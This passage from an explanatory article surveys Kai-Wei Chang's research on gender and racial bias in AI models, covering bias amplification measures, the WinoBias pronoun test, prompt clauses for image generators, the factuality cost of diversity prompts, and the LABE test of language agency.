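from object to gender: P(Â | T) − P(A | T)

P(T̂ | A) is the share of photos of gender A in which the model predicts the object. To decide whether A and T go together, the new measure compares how often they occur together with how often they would by chance, which corrects the oven error. When they occur together less often than chance, the sign flips, so strengthening a negative link also counts as amplification. The new measure's drawback is that it needs the true labels of the test photos, whereas the 2017 measure needed only the predictions.

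One experiment shows why the two directions matter. Wang and Russakovsky covered up the people in the photos, which should make it harder for gender to influence the choice of objects. The old measure rose from 0.010 to 0.019, as if hiding people had made the bias worse. Under the new measure, the influence of gender on objects fell from about 0.001 to −0.005. The influence of objects on gender rose from 0.027 to 0.049, because the model had to guess a hidden person's gender from the surroundings.

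They also found a much simpler remedy for COCO. The model labeled 75.6% of people as men, but the true figure was 71.2%. They raised the score required to label a person as a man until the totals matched, which cut the old measure from 0.040 to 0.001. The 2017 remedy had reached only 0.021. This is a serious objection to the 2017 remedy, at least for COCO (they did not test imSitu). Large errors for individual objects can still cancel out and leave an average near zero, but the same is true of the averages in the 2017 paper.

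Wang and Russakovsky suggested an even simpler step for many uses, not predicting gender at all. They also warned that bias amplification is measured against the training data, so a perfectly accurate model would score zero however skewed the data were. The 2017 remedy has the same limit, since even if it had worked perfectly, it would have brought the share of men among cooks back to about 33%, not 50%.

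In a 2019 study that Ordóñez-Román describes, the same five researchers picked COCO photos so that men and women were equally common, then tried to guess a person's gender from the objects alone. Their guesses were right about 10 percentage points more often with the model's predicted objects than with the true objects, after they had added random errors to the true ones to make both sets equally accurate. Balancing the numbers of men and women therefore did not stop the model from amplifying gender bias. In 2020, Shengyu Jia, Tao Meng, Zhao and Chang found amplification in the model's probabilities as well as in its final predictions, and reported a way to remove nearly all of it.

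The idea has outlasted the original formula. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision*, a 2024 survey, credits the 2017 paper with the first use of "bias amplification" in this sense. *DPA* (2024) proposes a newer measure and follows Wang and Russakovsky in separating the two directions.

### WinoBias: testing pronouns

At the end of the 2017 paper, the group named pronoun resolution as a possible next step. Pronoun resolution is part of coreference resolution, which Chang had worked on at Illinois. When the next paper came out in 2018, Chang and Zhao were at UCLA, while Wang and Ordóñez were still at Virginia.

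Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, presented WinoBias, a set of 3,160 test sentences about people in 40 occupations. A pair on one of its two patterns might be:

- The carpenter thanked the receptionist because she had found the keys.
- The carpenter thanked the receptionist because he had found the keys.

In both sentences the pronoun refers to the receptionist, because people thank whoever found the keys. A system that links "she" to the receptionist but "he" to the carpenter is relying on a stereotype. In the second pattern, grammar alone shows who the pronoun refers to, as in "The carpenter greeted the receptionist and then asked him for the keys".

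The group took the occupations from US Department of Labor statistics for 2017. If most people in an occupation were women, a sentence linking it to "she" counted as stereotyped and one linking it to "he" as counter-stereotyped. For occupations with mostly men, the labels were reversed. This works well for carpenters (2% women) and receptionists (90%), but it makes "editor" a female stereotype at 52%.

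The group tested a system built on hand-written rules, one that used many hand-designed features, and a neural network that was then the best published system. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of a system's links that are correct with the share of the correct links it finds. All three systems scored higher on the stereotyped sentences, by an average of 21.1 points across both patterns. On the first pattern, the rule-based system scored 76.7 on stereotyped sentences and 37.5 on the others.

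*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018), a separate paper with the same main title by Rudinger and colleagues, reported a similar test at about the same time. It also found gender bias in three systems, and the bias for each occupation correlated with employment statistics.

One likely cause was the training text. In OntoNotes, the standard collection for this task, more than 80% of the people referred to by gendered pronouns were male, and mentions of men were more than twice as likely to include a job title. The 2017 remedy was practical only for models with a particular structure, so the group instead made a second copy of OntoNotes with the genders swapped, turning "she" into "he" and "mother" into "father", and trained the systems on both copies. Because a name like "John" has no obvious female version, they replaced names with codes such as "E1". In the combined text, an occupation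 appears equally often with "he" and "she", so gender is no longer a useful clue.

The group also gave the neural system debiased word embeddings, made with the 2016 method of Bolukbasi, Chang and others. The table shows the system's scores on the first pattern, and the last column gives its score on ordinary OntoNotes text. Every version except the original replaced names with codes. That change alone left a gap of more than 20 points.

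| Neural system | Stereotyped | Counter-stereotyped | Gap | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.0 | 49.4 | 26.6 | 67.7 |
| Debiased embeddings | 67.2 | 59.3 | 7.9 | 66.5 |
| Gender-swapped text | 65.1 | 59.2 | 5.9 | 66.2 |
| Both | 63.9 | 62.8 | 1.1 | 66.3 |

The system got better at the counter-stereotyped sentences and worse at the stereotyped ones, where it had been getting some answers right by relying on the stereotype. Its average score across the two hardly changed. The result is also relevant to the dispute over debiased embeddings. They removed much of the measured bias in a working system, although Gonen and Goldberg later showed that a program can still recover gender stereotypes from them.

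Swapping helped some systems more than others. It cut the feature-based system's gap on the first pattern only from 9.1 to 7.7. Balancing that system's lists of how often each noun appears as male or female cut the gap to 0.2.

WinoBias sentences are designed to be hard. Ordinary text usually has other clues to whom a pronoun refers, and swapping the genders in OntoNotes test passages lowered the neural system's score only from 66.4 to 65.9. Zhao and colleagues also cautioned that the test can show that a system is biased but not that it is free of bias.

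Other researchers have questioned what the test measures. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues examined four tests of stereotyping, including WinoBias, and found that such tests often lack a clear account of what they are meant to measure. The use of labor statistics is one example. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model fill in missing pronouns and occupations, and measured how strongly the occupation affected the choice of pronoun. The model amplified bias by 0.137 when the standard was equal shares of "he" and "she", but the same answers gave −0.125 when the standard was the labor figures from WinoBias, which would mean the model had reduced bias.

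## UCLA and Amazon, 2018–2026: generative models, awards and public views

At UCLA, Chang and his students ran their pronoun test with ELMo, an early example of the language models that were replacing static word embeddings. In slides from his years as an assistant professor, Chang reports that adding ELMo made the neural pronoun system more accurate overall but widened the gap between its scores on stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences by three points, to 29.6. ELMo's numbers for a word like "driver" also contained information about the driver's gender from elsewhere in the sentence, and they represented a man's gender 14% more accurately than a woman's.

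The same slides describe a case in which the overall accuracy gap hid a much larger one. A program that flags toxic comments had an accuracy gap of 4.8% between comments about white people and comments about Black people, which looks modest because two random halves of the data differed by 2.4%. The group then used LOGAN, a method that clusters similar comments to find sets with a large gap, and found a set about politics where the gap was about 19%.

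These programs sort or link text that people have written, but models such as GPT-2 generate new text, which can itself contain stereotypes. In his slides, Chang compares how GPT-2 continues "The Black person worked as" and "The White person worked as". His group's best-documented later work on bias examined generated text and images.

### Posts and awards

Chang was still an assistant professor in July 2021, according to UCLA Samueli's *Computer Scientists Receive Inaugural Google Research Awards* (2021). He was an associate professor by February 2023, when he was interviewed for Amazon Science's *AAAI*, about the large AI conference of that name. He is now a full professor. The exact dates of his promotions are hard to establish, partly because UCLA is slow to update its pages. His faculty profile has "Professor" at the top but "associate professor" in the text below. UCLA DataX's page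 still lists him as an associate professor but also as co-director of its AI Technology Center, so he may have taken that post before his latest promotion.

In February 2021 Chang won a Sloan Research Fellowship, a grant for early-career scientists. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan-born UCLA professor awarded 2021 Sloan Research Fellowship* (2021) gives no reason for the award beyond his research into artificial intelligence. His faculty profile also lists awards from Facebook in 2019, Amazon in 2020 and Google in 2021.

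The Facebook award was for computationally efficient language processing, a topic close to his work on LIBLINEAR. Google gave him $60,000 to study whether a model trained in one language can be guaranteed to work in others. Cho-Jui Hsieh, his coauthor on dual coordinate descent and by then a colleague at UCLA, won the same award for work on training neural networks. Chang was still receiving funding for research on efficiency and robustness several years after his first papers on bias.

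Chang also helps organize the Trustworthy NLP workshops, which cover fairness, safety and related problems in language processing. He writes on his home page that he has done so since 2020. The first proceedings appeared in 2021 and the fifth in 2025, so 2020 may refer to the planning.

### The Amazon role

In February 2023 Chang was a Visiting Academic in Alexa AI, the part of Amazon behind its voice assistant. According to Amazon Science, his research there included the fairness of large language models. He later became an Amazon Scholar at Amazon AGI (artificial general intelligence), according to the DataX page, which is undated and gives his old academic rank. On his more up-to-date home page, Chang mentions long experience in industry but no Amazon post, so he may have left or may not list it.

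It is also unclear which papers came out of the job. Tree-of-Traversals (2024) is a likely candidate because Amazon published its code. The method lets a language model search a database of linked facts. Chang wrote the paper with Rahul Gupta, Ninareh Mehrabi, Anil Ramakrishna and others. Members of the same team also worked with him on finding prompts that make image generators produce unsafe pictures, creating examples to train safer language models, and making models forget sensitive content. Several of them edited the 2025 workshop proceedings with him.

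The three bias studies below had only UCLA authors. Amazon supported the first with cloud computing credits and helped to fund the second.

### Adding a sentence to the prompt

By 2022, programs that generate images from written prompts had made more of the public aware of the problem of stereotypes. Given the prompt "a photo of a lawyer", such programs tended to draw a white man. That July, NBC News published an article on bias in OpenAI's DALL·E 2, and Chang's faculty profile lists the article among his press coverage.

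In *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?* (2022), Bansal, Yin and colleagues tested a simple remedy that leaves the model unchanged and adds a clause to the prompt, such as "if all individuals can be a lawyer irrespective of their gender". The clause gives no visual hint about whom to draw. Chang was the senior author, and his Sloan fellowship helped pay for the work.

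The group wrote 246 prompts about professions, clothing and weddings, and gave them to three public models. To measure diversity, they added up the differences between the number of men and women for each profession, then divided by the total number of images. A score of 0 means an even split for every profession, and 1 means that the images of each profession show only one gender. For example, if nine pictures of doctors show eight men and one woman, and nine of police officers show six men and three women, the differences are 7 and 3, and the score is 10/18, or 0.56.

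The group used CLIP, a program that matches pictures with text, to classify each image for the full set of professions as showing a man or a woman. Its labels matched those of human judges 78–85% of the time. As a control, the group also tried moral statements unrelated to gender.

| Clause added to the prompt | minDALL·E | DALL·E-mini | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
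| Anyone can do the job "irrespective of their gender" | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| All genders can do the job | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Honesty is the best policy | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Compassion is the basis of morality | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The "irrespective" wording lowered the score for all three models. But the clause about compassion worked better for DALL·E-mini, and a small change of wording made minDALL·E's images less diverse than they were with no clause. This suggests that the models were not following the instruction as a person would. When the group deleted "irrespective of their gender" from two of DALL·E-mini's prompts, the usual stereotypes came back. Yet they found that exact phrase only once in the training captions they searched, so they couldn't explain its effect.

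The clause sometimes reversed a stereotype instead of balancing the genders. With it, Stable Diffusion generated more women than men as police officers, and DALL·E-mini generated men when asked for a person wearing makeup.

Bansal and colleagues concluded that image quality did not decline, but this was not true of every model. For police officers and doctors, human judges accepted an average of 8.5 out of nine Stable Diffusion images as good depictions of the prompt without the gender clause, and three with it. The model also often put several people in one picture, and the group left these images out of the diversity score when judges couldn't assign them to one gender.

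In the paper's limitations section, the group wrote that they were studying how models respond to the method, not arguing that it reduces bias in practice. Chang was less guarded in his interview with Amazon Science a few months later. He said that a model asked for a doctor will probably draw a man, but "you can correct this by giving a description together with the prompt". He mentioned more diverse training data as an alternative. An interview leaves less room for caveats than a paper, but the 2022 results better support the claim that adding a description sometimes works.

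### The factuality tax

An invented doctor can be shown as any gender or race, but a picture of a historical event is inaccurate if it changes the gender or race of the people involved. In 2024, users complained that commercial image generators were misrepresenting historical figures for the sake of diversity, and Google paused the generation of people in its Gemini model. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) set out to measure the problem in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. Chang was again the senior author, and one of the two instructions they tested was the "irrespective" clause from his group's 2022 paper.

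They built DoFaiR, a test set of 756 entries. Each entry lists a historical event, a group of participants, and the races or genders that were present. The language model GPT-4o proposed the events, a program retrieved passages about them from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o used the passages to fill in the answers. Two volunteers checked 130 entries and judged about 93% of the answers correct.

The group then asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion for pictures of the participants. A program called FairFace found the faces and assigned each to one of seven racial groups and one of two genders. (FairFace judges only how a face looks, and it can be wrong.)

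An example shows how two of the group's measures work. Suppose everyone at a historical event was white, and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people. The picture is right about five of the seven racial groups, one that was present and four that were absent, so its accuracy is 5/7, or 71%. It shows two groups too many, an excess of 2/7, or 29%. The table gives the averages for DALL·E 3 with the 2022 clause, followed by three attempts to correct the errors it caused.

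| Prompt for DALL·E 3 | Accuracy, race | Excess, race | Accuracy, gender | Excess, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | 64.9% | 19.0% | 78.4% | 5.2% |
| 2022 clause | 56.4% | 31.0% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Clause and step-by-step reasoning | 62.9% | 23.5% | 71.8% | 22.6% |
| Clause and facts recalled by a language model | 60.9% | 26.3% | 78.1% | 10.4% |
| Clause and facts from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 14.4% | 79.3% | 0.9% |

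The clause lowered accuracy by between eight and nine points for both race and gender. Even without the clause, DALL·E 3 was wrong about more than a third of the racial groups and already showed too many of them. Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell less, from 63.7% to 60.8% on race.

To correct this, the group had a language model state the relevant history first and put it into the prompt. Telling the model to think step by step worked less well. It sometimes stated correctly that only men had taken part in an event, but then described how to add women because the clause seemed to require them.

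The Wikipedia version did best, and even beat the prompt with no clause. But it had an advantage, because it retrieved its facts with the same kind of search the group had used to make the answer key. If Wikipedia was wrong or the search missed something, the repair and the key could easily share the error. The tiny average excess for gender also understates the errors, because pictures with too many genders cancel out those with too few. About a fifth of the gender judgments were still wrong.

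The results show that a developer can't safely add the 2022 clause to every prompt, though it may still be useful for one like "a photo of a doctor". In 2025 Chang and another group of coauthors built a test for language models based on the same distinction, with separate questions about what the statistics are and what would be fair.

### Language agency: who leads and who helps

Reference letters can praise everyone and still describe people differently. "She is always willing to help her students" and "he transformed the department" are both praise, but only the second describes a leader. Psychologists use "agentic" for language about taking charge, influencing others and starting things, and "communal" for language about caring, helping and keeping up relationships.

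Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, built a test called LABE (Language Agency Bias Evaluation) for this difference. Wan and Chang presented the final version in Vienna in July 2025, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The test has three steps:

1. Give a language model 5,400 prompts, for 2,400 biographies, 2,400 reference letters and 600 reviews of professors. Each prompt states a person's gender and race (white, Black, Hispanic or Asian).
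2. Have a classifier label every sentence of the output as agentic or communal. For each social group, subtract the percentage of communal sentences from the percentage of agentic ones.
3. Compute the variance of these differences across the groups. It is zero if the model describes every group with the same mix. Variance is a squared measure, so a score four times as high means a spread twice as wide.

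The classifier matters most, because older studies had counted words from fixed lists. A list that contains "leader" misses a sentence like "He has completed multiple marathons". To train the classifier, Wan and Chang had GPT-3.5 write an agentic and a communal version of sentences from biographies, and two people checked the labels. The classifier labeled 91.7% of test sentences correctly, compared with 46.7% for word lists.

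They tested three models from 2023 and 2024. The scores below are averages over the three kinds of text. "Gender and race combined" compares eight groups, such as Black women and Asian men.

| Model | Gender | Race | Gender and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 34.6 | 25.1 | 43.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 52.0 | 28.7 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.1 | 46.2 | 74.1 |

All three models tended to describe men in more agentic terms than women. The reviews written by ChatGPT and Llama 3 described Black women in the least agentic terms of all eight groups of professors.

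Wan and Chang stress that the combined scores are the highest. Much of this is because a comparison of eight groups includes both gender and race differences. If the two simply added up, the combined scores would be about 41, 54 and 68, assuming equal groups and the usual sample variance. The measured scores are only slightly higher. The models did describe Black women as less agentic, but the scores show little sign of an extra penalty beyond the separate ones for gender and race.

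They also report that the models were more gender-biased than human writers. This is well supported for professor reviews, where they used real student reviews from RateMyProfessors. But they found no public collection of reference letters, so for the "human" letters they used text written by language models given detailed biographies.

Next they tried to reduce the bias by adding an instruction to be fair at the end of the prompt. On a smaller set of 96 prompts for each kind of text, the instruction made overall bias worse in four of nine cases. The bias score rose from 33.7 to 86.4 for Mistral's reference letters and fell from 60.2 to 9.5 for Llama 3's professor reviews. Some of these changes are probably noise, because even without the instruction, Llama 3's reviews scored 60.2 on the small set and 92.9 on the full one.

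Their own method uses the classifier to find communal sentences and prompts the model to rewrite only those. It gave the lowest overall bias in five of the nine cases but made bias worse in three. In one of those three, Mistral's reviews, the agentic share rose from 48% to 65% for white men and from 38% to 51% for Black women, so the gap between them grew.

The method also edits out descriptions of helpfulness. In one example, it changes a professor who "goes out of her way" to make sure that students keep up into one who does so by "implementing effective teaching strategies". In a real reference letter, that edit could add a claim the writer never meant to make.

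### The rest of the group's research

Bias is now a small part of the research in Chang's group. His home page lists five research areas, and fairness is one of several topics in the last, "Trustworthy AI". The group's best-known work in other areas includes VisualBERT, one of the first models to combine images and language, and MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about pictures that developers have used in releases of Gemini and Grok.

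More recently the group has worked on unlearning, the removal of private or copyrighted content from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Most methods make the model forget every word of a document, including ordinary words it needs elsewhere. In 2025 Wan, Chang and others proposed a method that targets only the words carrying the unwanted information. Chang also helped run a public contest on unlearning that year, which drew more than 100 entries.

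In 2026 Di Wu, Chang and others presented Deep Policy Research, a system that drafts content moderation policies, the rules a service uses to decide what to remove. The web page for Wan and Chang's language agency study also lists a 2026 paper on bias in how models write interview scripts for cultural insiders and outsiders.

### Public views

Chang's recorded public comments are mostly about practical ways to make models more reliable. In the 2023 interview with Amazon Science, he recalled asking a model for a short biography of himself. The output correctly described him as a UCLA professor who works on language processing, but credited him with an award he had never won. He said that models need "some kind of fact checker" to filter their output. His group's 2024 fix for generated historical images uses a similar idea, looking up the facts before drawing.

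He also talked about making models follow rules. A user might want a story that contains certain words and has a happy tone, but the main model may not place the words correctly. Chang's approach trains a second, smaller network that turns the overall rule into word-by-word guidance for the main model. The 2017 remedy for image labels had also left the trained model unchanged and adjusted its outputs to meet a limit. In the slides for *Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, a talk from about 2023, Chang presents this kind of control as one of four responses to bias, along with admitting a system's limitations, understanding the harms, and building data and tools for studying how models behave.

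One harm in those slides concerns official records of violent deaths. Coreference resolution programs do badly on records about gay, lesbian and bisexual people, and Chang warned in his earlier slides that such errors could affect policy, because young people in this group are at higher risk of suicide. He ends the 2023 talk with open questions for researchers in law and AI, including how to train developers in ethics and whether certificates or licenses could guide ethical practice. He does not argue for or against licensing.
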